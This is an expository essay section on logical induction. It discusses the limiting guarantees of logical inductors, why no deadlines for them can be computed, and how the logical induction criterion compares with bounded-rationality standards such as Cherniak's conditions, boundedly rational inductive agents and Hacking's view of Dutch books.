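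The limits of Ana's prices are also coherent. Every provable sentence has a limit of $1, every disprovable sentence has a limit of $0, and the limits for the remaining sentences obey the probability axioms. No program can compute all these limits exactly, since it could then decide which sentences are provable. The prices on any particular day can be much less coherent than the limits. In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, each day's column has only finitely many prices above 0, so infinitely many tautologies have a price of 0 every day and no column is ever coherent.

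A reasoner could reach the right limits for provable sentences without any insight, by pricing every sentence at $0 until a proof appears and at $1 afterwards. A logical inductor does better. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers every input at once. For each n, the claim "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. The claims are quick to write down even if the runs take very long. If the nth run takes 2ⁿ days, the deductive process won't settle the hundredth claim until about day 10³⁰.

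Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Ana's price for the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows. They call this *provability induction*, and it holds for every sequence of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time. If Ana priced the latest claim below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, gain at least 10 cents, and repeat this with the next claim priced that low. Garrabrant and colleagues compare Ana to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

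Ana also learns how claims are related. For each input, exactly one of "the program outputs 0", "the program outputs 1" and "the program outputs 2" is true. As n grows, the sum of her three prices for input n on day n approaches $1, even while she doesn't know which claim is true.

### The digits of π

For some sequences of claims, the best an efficient reasoner can do is to learn how often they are true. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, to choose positions in the decimal expansion of π. The nth claim is that the digit at the nth position is a 7. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, where the digits are 1, 6 and 5, so the first three claims are false. The fourth position is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3, and nobody will ever compute the digit there, even though the claim about it is short.

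If 7s turn up in one position out of ten and Ana has no efficient way to tell which, her price for the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. Suppose it stayed at 15 cents instead. A trader that sold one share of each of ten claims would take in $1.50 and typically pay out $1, gaining 5 cents per claim on average. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a buyer would gain the same amount. At 10 cents, neither gains anything on average.

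The seller can't sell a share every day, because the deductive process takes so long to settle the claims. After 1,000 unsettled sales, there would be possible worlds in which all 1,000 digits are 7s and the seller is down $850. It has to wait for each claim to be settled before it sells shares in another. It also has to limit its bets, for example by selling just enough shares that a 7 would cost it a third of its money. If it starts with $1, and 100 of its first 1,000 settled claims are true, it will then have about $54,000. The waits are extremely long, but they don't matter under the definition of exploitation.

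The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the digits of π are *pseudorandom* for Ana. Roughly, this means that no efficient rule, even one that uses her prices, can pick out infinitely many of the claims among which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The price of 10 cents is temporary, because each claim is either provable or disprovable, so its price eventually goes to $1 or $0.

A reasoner can set sensible prices and still have a bad record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where the claims in each group are all true or all false, depending on one remote digit of π. Ana should price each claim at 50 cents. If the group of a billion turns out to be true, at least 90% of the claims up to that point are true, and she will look far too cautious. If the next group is false, she will look far too confident. For sequences like this, their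 general result on calibration guarantees only that the average price returns to the actual frequency of truth infinitely often.

### How long the reasoner may take

| Result | What happens | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of each sentence approaches a limit. | Eventually, with no stated deadline |
| Coherence | The limits obey the probability axioms. | In the limit, but not necessarily on any day |
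| Provability induction | The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1. | For each margin of error, from some day N onwards |
| Pseudorandom claims | The price of the nth claim on day n approaches the frequency of true claims. | For each margin of error, from some day N onwards |

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns such patterns in a "timely manner", but their definition of the phrase sets no limit on N. Someone betting on the sequence's thirtieth digit on day 30 cannot tell from the theorem whether 30 days are enough.

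They also prove that no program can calculate a deadline for every provable sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and name a day after which, if the sentence is provable, its price will always be above 99 cents, and could do the same for 99.9 cents and every closer margin. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence is provable by running two searches at once:

1. The first looks for a proof. If there is one, this search will find it.
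2. The second looks for a day after one of the deadlines on which the price is too low. If there is no proof, the limit of the price is below $1, so this search will find such a day.

One of the searches must succeed, so together they would decide what is provable in arithmetic, which no procedure can do. The same argument applies to provability induction, since a sequence of theorems can be one theorem repeated forever. This holds for every logical inductor, so a better algorithm would not help.

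### Ruining any finite number of days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, and that such changes can't turn any other sequence of prices into one. They call this *closure under finite perturbations*. For example, a reasoner could price every sentence at 0 on the 23rd day, including "1 + 1 = 2", and still meet the logical induction criterion.

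The reason is easiest to see when each column has only finitely many prices above 0. Suppose a trader exploits the altered prices. A second trader can store the altered column for day 23 and use it whenever the first trader would look up that day's prices, so it makes the same trades against the original prices. The two traders pay or receive different amounts only for the shares they trade on day 23, so if they trade 100 shares that day, they end up at most $100 apart. The first trader's possible gains are unlimited and its losses are limited. A fixed difference changes neither fact, so the second trader exploits the original prices.

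The same argument works for any finite number of altered days. Ana could fill in a column of nonsense every day for 30,000 days, about 82 years, and her prices would still meet the criterion if a program then took over her spreadsheet and continued it properly. She could also have excellent prices for 82 years and fail, if the program that took over priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. The criterion therefore can't be used to judge the belief state on any given day, or any finite series of belief states. Asymptotic bounded optimality has a similar gap, since it doesn't depend on how a program does on any problem below some level of complexity.

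### Neither standard implies the other

A logical inductor can fail Cherniak's minimal inference condition for a whole lifetime. Suppose Ana's spreadsheet includes sentences about the weather, and her deductive process adds what she observes. She wants to live, and she acts on her prices. Every day she prices "it is raining", "if it rains, the dam will break" and "if the dam breaks, I will drown" at 99 cents each, but "I will drown" at 1 cent. She treats every other useful conclusion the same way for all 30,000 days of her life, and a logical inductor continues the spreadsheet after she dies. The whole sequence meets the logical induction criterion, although Ana never made a useful inference. Cherniak would deny that the numbers in her spreadsheet were ever her beliefs.

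Conversely, suppose Ana's friend Ben lives forever. He moves away from dams that are about to break, corrects most of the contradictions he notices, and generally draws the conclusions he needs. But every day he prices both "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even" and its negation at 40 cents, though he has no use for the digit. Ben meets Cherniak's conditions every day, because they don't require him to remove every inconsistency. This one mistake still makes him fail the logical induction criterion, because a trader can gain 20 cents a day without any risk by buying both.

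This half of the proof requires Ben to be immortal, because whatever prices he gives in an ordinary lifetime, some logical inductor gives the same prices on the same days. Nothing a person does in a finite life can therefore violate the logical induction criterion. Cherniak's conditions apply to what people do while they are alive, and although the conditions are vague, a person can fail them within days.

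### Are guarantees in the limit worth having?

*Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, posted by IAFF User 240, argues that the criterion is too weak to single out methods that work well in finite time. The criterion depends on whether a trader can make unlimited profit, but not on how soon the reasoner stops the trader from profiting.

The critic compares two ways of finding a number at which a function equals zero, using x² − 2, which is zero at the square root of 2. Newton's method starts from 1 and reaches 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, which is correct to within about two millionths after three steps. The other method tries all the fractions in an arbitrary order and keeps the best one so far. It also eventually gets as close as anyone could want, but it may try a billion fractions above 100 first. In the critic's view, it succeeds only by "satisfying your technical criteria but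 not the intuitions behind them".

The critic also points out that the results hold for one trader at a time. For each trader there is a day by which the reasoner has nearly stopped losing money to it, but there may be no single day that works for all of them. In the program Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many traders have joined the combined trader by any given day, so the rest have not yet influenced the prices.

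Defenders of logical induction replied that theoretical computer science has many results about the limit, and that these often come before results about finite cases. The law of large numbers, for instance, implies that the proportion of heads approaches one half as the number of fair coin tosses grows, but it doesn't give the number of tosses needed to get close. Later results show that after 10,000 tosses, the chance that the proportion is off by more than two percentage points is less than one in a thousand. On this view, Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a reasoner can have all these properties together, and others can now look for faster methods.

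This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the comparison with coin tosses is too favourable. Statisticians can say how many tosses are enough, while no program can calculate a deadline for every provable sentence. A result can also be true in the limit but make no practical difference. For example, OpenAI's 2026 method for 3-SAT is faster than exhaustive search in the limit, but not on any input that a computer could store.

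Another reply is that the critic wants something impossible. Suppose Ana is uncertain about four remote digits of π and gives each of the 10,000 possibilities the same price, a hundredth of a cent. Some efficient trader happens to have the correct digits written into its program, so it can turn $1 into $10,000 even though Ana has done nothing wrong. However long she reasons, some lucky trader will be able to do this on new questions, so no reasoner can reach a day after which every trader's profits are small.

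A single trader can also look for incoherence across a growing set of sentences, search for several kinds of proof and test many statistical patterns. Once Ana has stopped losing money to such a trader, she has learned many things at once, but this does not establish when that will happen.

### Counting mistakes

Solomonoff's theory of prediction has a similar problem with deadlines, but it limits the number of mistakes. It halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. If a 100-bit program produces the sequence, the product of the probabilities that the method gives to the symbols that actually occur never falls below 1/2¹⁰⁰. Each time the method gives the correct next symbol a probability below one half, this product falls by more than half, so this can happen at most 100 times, although nobody can say when.

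Defenders proposed measuring a logical inductor in the same way, by how much each trader can gain rather than when it stops gaining. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct does limit each trader's gains. Suppose the deductive process has listed "1 + 1 = 2", but the program's price for it is still below 90 cents on some days. A trader starts with $1, and on each of those days it buys one share for every dollar it has. Each share is certain to pay $1, so the trader's money grows by at least 10% each time. If it is the tenth trader on the list, its $1 version has a weight of 1/2,048 in the combined trader and can gain at most 3 × 2,048 = $6,144. Growing by 10% each time, its money would pass that limit at the 92nd step. So once this trader has joined, the price can be below 90 cents on at most 91 days.

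Each further place on the list adds about seven days to this limit. The criterion holds whatever the order of the list, but the order greatly affects the limit. If the program lists traders by length, one with a program of 1,000 bits may be near place 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the limit is then about 8 × 10³⁰¹ days. If the program instead halved a trader's weight for each extra bit, as Solomonoff's theory does with hypotheses, the limit would be about 7,300 days, or 20 years. Defenders suggested favouring simple traders for this reason.

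The critic accepts that the criterion and some further condition might together pick out a promising class of methods, but says the further condition would then be responsible for the good performance. The calculation supports this point, because the criterion is equally compatible with limits of 20 years and of 10³⁰¹ days.

The calculation is also much less useful for theorems that don't have a proof yet. The slow program's nth run takes 2ⁿ days, so a trader that buys shares in the tenth claim on day 10 isn't paid until day 1,024. If it then buys shares in claim 1,024, it isn't paid until about day 10³⁰⁸. The limit may still allow it only 91 purchases, but Ana will die before the third, and her prices could be wrong for most of the time between purchases.

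Some later work supplies bounds or efficient methods for related problems. *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* proves an upper bound on what an agent loses while it learns, when its hypotheses describe the world only in part. The algorithm it uses forms beliefs much as a logical inductor does, then chooses actions based on them. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) presents an efficient counterpart to Solomonoff's method for sequences that an efficient randomized program can generate, though the result depends on an assumption about time-bounded computation. Both are evidence that theories of ideal learning can lead to more definite guarantees, but neither settles how soon a reasoner should believe an unproved theorem.

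Closing the gap with Cherniak's conditions would require a method that a real machine can run, and a proof that its prices are off by more than, say, 10 cents on at most a stated number of questions. That number would have to be small compared with the number of questions that come up in a lifetime, at least for simple patterns. The bound could be a deadline that depends on the length of the shortest proof, or one that covers only a subject with a decision procedure, such as propositional logic, but it could not be a deadline for all provable sentences. With such a bound, an observer could judge from Ana's prices after ten years that she should have done better by now.

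## Whose limits set the standard, and why exploitability should matter

Even with a bound on Ana's mistakes, we would need to know what she was able to work out before we could fairly blame her for them. Cherniak's norm for reasoning well covers only inferences that are feasible for the person, and Russell and Subramanian compare a program only with others that the same machine can run. Both approaches start from a particular reasoner's limits, whereas the logical induction criterion limits the traders. The reasoner can be any program, however slow, and the one that Garrabrant and colleagues construct needs far more computation than the traders it resists.

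### A reasoner no stronger than its critics

Suppose Ana does her calculations on a laptop, and Ben uses a data centre that is a million times as fast. Bounded optimality sets a higher standard for Ben, because many more programs can finish in time on his hardware. The logical induction criterion tests both of them against the same traders, and Ben can pass even if he wastes nearly all of his computing time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that the theory of logical inductors still lacks upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and usable estimates of how much computation it needs for a given task.

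No reasoner can meet the criterion if it has no more time than the traders have. Suppose Ana's prices come from a polynomial-time program. The rule that strategies must be continuous no longer protects her from losing money on sentences about their own prices, such as one that is true exactly if she prices it below 50 cents. A trader has time to run her program, find out the price, and then choose "buy one share" or "sell one share", whichever will make money. An order for a fixed number of shares counts as a continuous strategy. If the trader waits for each result before it trades again, it exploits her. So no logical inductor can produce its prices in polynomial time. Similar arguments apply to other time limits, and in general Ana is safe only from traders that cannot run her program.

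This imbalance makes the criterion fairer in one respect. A reasoner that has time to run every trader's strategy can't excuse its losses by saying the strategies were too hard to carry out. People don't have that much time. Suppose the days are real days, and Ana makes one inference a second for 16 hours, or 57,600 a day. A trader that takes n² steps on day n takes 900 million on day 30,000, more than 15,000 times the number of inferences Ana makes that day. If the trader makes money from her, that may show only that it is faster.

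### How fast should the traders be?

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly because it makes traders easy to combine in proofs. They note that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give faster but "dumber" inductors. Their construction would also work with linear-time traders, though the prices would lack some of the properties they prove.

In *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, Garrabrant calls the choice "rather arbitrary" and proves that a logical inductor contains another that resists much stronger traders. The second inductor's spreadsheet has only the first's columns for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, with the nth column coming from day 2^(2ⁿ). If the deductive process is read on the same days, this spreadsheet resists every trader that runs in exponential time.

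Suppose a trader exploited the shorter spreadsheet and needed 2^(n³) steps to write its strategy for the nth column. A second trader could make the same trades against the full spreadsheet and do nothing on the other days. Its time limit is polynomial in the day number, which soon becomes enormous.

| Column kept (n) | Day in the full spreadsheet | Steps the strategy takes, 2^(n³) |
|---|---|---|
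| 3 | 256 | about 130 million |
| 5 | about 4.3 × 10⁹ | about 4.3 × 10³⁷ |
| 9 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | about 2.8 × 10²¹⁹ |
| 10 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

From the tenth column onwards, the day number is larger than the number of steps. If the second trader skips the first nine columns, its worth changes by only a fixed amount and it runs in polynomial time. It would then exploit the original prices, which no polynomial-time trader can do. The converse of the theorem fails, because a spreadsheet could be excellent on these days and contain nonsense on all the others.

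If only the limit matters, the theorem makes the choice of polynomial time fairly harmless. The columns that are kept approach the same limits as the full spreadsheet, so strengthening the traders this way amounts to using a slower calendar. But Ana would reach only three of those columns in a life of 30,000 days, and she would not reach the fifth for nearly 12 million years.

If exploitation is supposed to show that somebody reasons badly, the choice of trader class is still arbitrary. Suppose no trader that takes about n² steps can exploit Ana's prices, but one that takes n³ steps can. Whether she is irrational seems to depend on whether she could have used that trader's method herself, and can hardly depend on which class of traders makes the proofs easier. The criterion doesn't take into account which methods she could have used.

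### Judging choices instead of prices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge an agent by its choices. Each day the agent picks one option from a finite list, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a rival strategy that recommends an option each day and promises a reward. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis on any day the hypothesis promises more than the agent estimates.

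An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. For any margin above zero, however small, the average of (estimate − reward) over all days so far eventually stays below that margin.
- It covers every hypothesis in the class. Either it rejects the hypothesis on only finitely many days, or it tests the hypothesis by taking the recommended option on some days, and the hypothesis does badly. Doing badly means that the running total of (reward − promise) over the tests, read on the days of rejection, falls without limit.

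The class might contain every hypothesis that a program can compute within a certain time, so this theory also limits the rivals.

Suppose Ana chooses each day between a fixed sum and a bet that pays $1 if some remote binary digit of π is a 1. The fixed sum alternates between 60 cents and 30 cents. Half of the digits are 1s, but she cannot predict them. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises that amount. The payoff always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's running total stays at zero, and Ana can reject it on only finitely many days. Her estimates must therefore eventually be at least as high as the fixed sum.

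Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. In tests the bet pays 50 cents on average, so after 1,000 tests the running total is about $10 and rising. Ana can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either, or similar ones that promise 49.9 or 49.99 cents. So her estimates must approach at least 60 cents on one kind of day and 50 cents on the other. Since she may not overestimate, she has to earn an average of 55 cents. She can do that only if she takes the 60 cents when it is available and bets otherwise, on nearly every day. Always taking the fixed sum would earn 45 cents on average, and always betting would earn 50.

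A hypothesis might recommend the bet and overestimate its payoff at 90 cents. Ana has to keep testing the hypothesis from time to time, but the tests return 40 cents less than the estimate on average, which justifies rejecting it.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding a daily auction among the hypotheses. Each one bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much go broke. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even a broke one can eventually bid again, but the total daily allowance shrinks towards zero.

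This agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses. If the hypotheses take about g(t) steps on day t, the agent takes about g(t) times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Some extra time is unavoidable if, on infinitely many days, the agent has at least two options and estimates less than the maximum reward. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses, one of them could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent was not going to choose, and promise the maximum reward. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often and never test it.

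The construction needs much less computation than the known one for logical inductors, but a slowly growing factor also makes the agent slow to consider new hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents are guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the limit. They say that no theory can specify how an agent should best use, for example, ten hours of computing on any problem it might face.

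They also wanted a theory for cases where an option's payoff depends on what the agent will choose. Suppose option A pays 50 cents, and option B pays $1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always took the better option would know its own choice in advance. If it knew that it would choose A, B would be worth $1, so it would choose B. If it knew that it would choose B, B would be worth nothing, so it would choose A. Such an agent therefore can't exist. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A, because A always pays the 50 cents predicted by the hypothesis that recommends it.

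The standard for boundedly rational inductive agents is more tolerant of rare mistakes than the logical induction criterion. Suppose Ana loses 20 cents to a bookie on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise chooses well. By day one million she has lost $4, or 0.0004 cents a day. Her average loss keeps shrinking toward zero, so she can still count as a boundedly rational inductive agent. But if she is judged as a logical inductor and loses the same 20 cents by pricing both a sentence and its negation at 40 cents on those days, a trader can buy both each time and make a total profit that grows without limit, so she fails the logical induction criterion.

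### A bookie who knows more logic

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking considered what a Dutch book proves about someone who hasn't yet seen a logical consequence of their beliefs. For example, suppose Ana gives 0.9 to each of three beliefs about the rain, the match and the pub, which together imply that the pub will be full. She gives that conclusion only 0.5 because she has never put the three beliefs together.

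She pays a bookie $2.70 for bets on the first three sentences and sells the bookie a bet on the fourth for 50 cents, so she is down $2.20. If the first three sentences are all true, she collects $3 but pays out $1 on the fourth. If any is false, she collects at most $2. Either way she loses at least 20 cents.

Ana can't see this yet. As far as she has worked out, the first three sentences might all be true and the pub might still be empty. In that case she would collect $3, pay out nothing and be 80 cents ahead. Hacking proposed that the possibilities relevant to a person's rationality are the ones that person does not know to be false. He also held that someone can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they have not yet drawn the conclusion. An empty pub is still possible for Ana, so from her point of view the bets are not a sure loss. The bookie's profit shows only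 that he has noticed something she has missed.

Once Ana sees that the conclusion follows, the empty pub is no longer possible for her in that case, and she has to raise 0.5 to at least 0.7 or lower some of the other numbers. The rules of probability therefore apply to her gradually, as she discovers the logical facts behind them. She has to be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one.

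This looks like an excuse for never thinking at all, but Hacking had an answer based on a theorem by I. J. Good, the statistician who named type II rationality. Before making a decision, a person who would use new information properly should never expect free information to make the decision worse. If thinking were free, Ana would have no reason to avoid it. Since it takes time and effort, she should think when she expects the benefit to outweigh them. Putting three short beliefs together takes a few seconds, so she is open to criticism if she fails to do it with $2.70 at stake. Hacking's account therefore depends on something like the resource view to explain when ignorance of logic is a fault.

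### A method that keeps working

Hacking's test applies to one moment at a time, so it misses some failures to learn. The slow program from the earlier example always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Every day, Ana prices the latest claim that it will do so at 40 cents. She doesn't yet know that the claim is true, so she passes his test. But the deductive process keeps proving old claims, and she never adjusts her price for new ones. A trader that repeatedly buys a share and waits for the proof can gain 60 cents each time, with no limit on the total.

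This trader knows no theorem that Ana doesn't, and it follows a rule she could have followed. The growing list of proofs gives her ever better reason to trust that rule. The trader that adds up her prices for a sentence and its negation uses an even simpler method. If she keeps losing to either trader, it is because she hasn't used a method available to her, not because a bookie happened to know a fact she didn't.

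A trader with the right digits of π written into its program is more like Hacking's bookie. Ana could copy its list, but she would have no reason to believe it over any other. Such a trader can win a lot of money, but each digit stops being profitable once the deductive process has settled it and Ana has corrected her price. A finite program can store only finitely many digits, so this profit runs out. Because the criterion counts only unlimited gains, it excludes much of the profit that traders make from isolated facts.

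A method can work forever and still be too demanding for a particular person to use. If the trader needs 900 million steps a day, Ana can't use its strategy, and telling her that it exists wouldn't show that she was careless. A trader's profit is good evidence of bad reasoning only if she could have carried out its method and had some reason to trust it.

### Refusing to bet

Ana could avoid all these losses by refusing to trade. The criterion treats each of her prices as an offer to buy or sell any number of shares, which almost nobody would make. Currency exchanges, for example, charge more for a currency than they pay for it. Suppose Ana thinks that "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even" and its negation are each 40% likely, but will pay only 30 cents for a $1 bet on either and charges 60 cents to sell one. A bookie who bought both bets from her would pay $1.20 and collect $1, and a bookie who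 sold her both would receive 60 cents and pay out $1. Her probabilities are incoherent, but a bookie can't use them to make a certain profit.

Whether someone is exploitable therefore depends on their willingness to trade as well as their beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues allow for this, since refusing can be one of the options. They prove that if one option each day guarantees a certain reward, and an efficient method can identify both the option and the reward, the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least as high as the average guarantee. If such an agent can always refuse to trade, a bookie can't keep taking money from it at a steady rate, but the agent doesn't need coherent beliefs to refuse.

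### Sentences that Ana doesn't care about

Traders can also profit from sentences that are useless to Ana. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their program may receive only lists of numbered sentences, such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". A trader's profit from such sentences counts in full even if none of Ana's decisions will ever depend on them.

Cherniak's norm covers only inferences that are apparently useful to the agent, and on the resource view a belief matters only through its effects on what the agent achieves. For a boundedly rational inductive agent, only rewards from decisions it actually faces count. If Ana had prices for 10,000 sentences and their negations, checking each pair for one second would take her nearly three hours a day, and by any of these other standards she could usually use that time better.

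One could restrict the criterion to traders that deal in sentences Ana cares about, but she often can't tell in advance which those are. Microbiologists before Fleming, for example, mistook a clue to penicillin for a nuisance. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that an agent with limited resources could consult a partly trained logical inductor about which other mathematical facts bear on its question. The inductor's output would be broad but shallow, so the agent would use it to decide where to look and do the detailed work by other means.

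The standards therefore differ on relevance. Someone can have a defective belief about a remote digit of π and be right to leave it alone. A defect that never goes away violates the logical induction criterion, however much effort it would take to repair.

### Bookies who never turn up

People also rarely meet anyone who is trying to exploit them in this way. Other dealers will take advantage of a currency dealer's inconsistent prices within seconds, but nobody is likely to keep buying bets from Ana on the digits of π. Frank Ramsey rightly thought that people are in a sense betting all the time, since someone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. But nobody chooses these everyday bets to guarantee that the person loses overall, so they are much less dangerous than a bookie's.

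Ramsey's defenders can reply that the bookie only dramatises a fault already in the beliefs, which is how the philosopher Brian Skyrms read him in the 1980s. Ana's two 40-cent bets on whether the train will be late together pay exactly a dollar, so she values the same dollar differently depending on how someone describes it. Whatever the right probabilities are, they add up to 1, so at least one of hers is too low by 0.1 or more, whether or not she ever bets.

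The reply works well against the objections about refusing to bet and the absence of bookies. It doesn't show that the fault is worth repairing, so the objection about useless sentences still stands. It also doesn't defend Dutch book arguments that depend on logic Ana hasn't worked out, because she can't see that her probabilities for the match and the pub don't fit together until she has drawn the conclusion.

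Garrabrant and colleagues also count a reasoner as exploited in some cases where nobody can make a Dutch book against her. Suppose Ana's sentences include the results of an endless series of coin tosses that nobody will ever observe, and she knows that the coin is fair. Every day she gives "the first n tosses all land heads" a probability of 1/2ⁿ, and her other probabilities fit with this. She is coherent, so she can't be Dutch-booked. But suppose that on each day n a trader buys a share in the sentence about the first n tosses. This trader exploits her, just as a trader buying daily would if her price for a single undecidable sentence kept halving. It never spends more than $1 in total, and after 30 days its shares are worth $30 if all 30 tosses landed heads.

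A logical inductor avoids this by keeping its limiting probability for "the first n tosses all land heads" above some fixed positive number, however large n is. This follows from a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues. In the limit, a logical inductor gives every finite series of results at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's theory gives it, and that theory favours simple patterns. This is sensible for someone who suspects the coin may have two heads. But Ana knows it is fair, and the chance that the trader's shares are worth $30 after 30 days is about one in a billion. The trader has bought lottery tickets at a fair price, which gives Ana no reason to change her mind about the coin.
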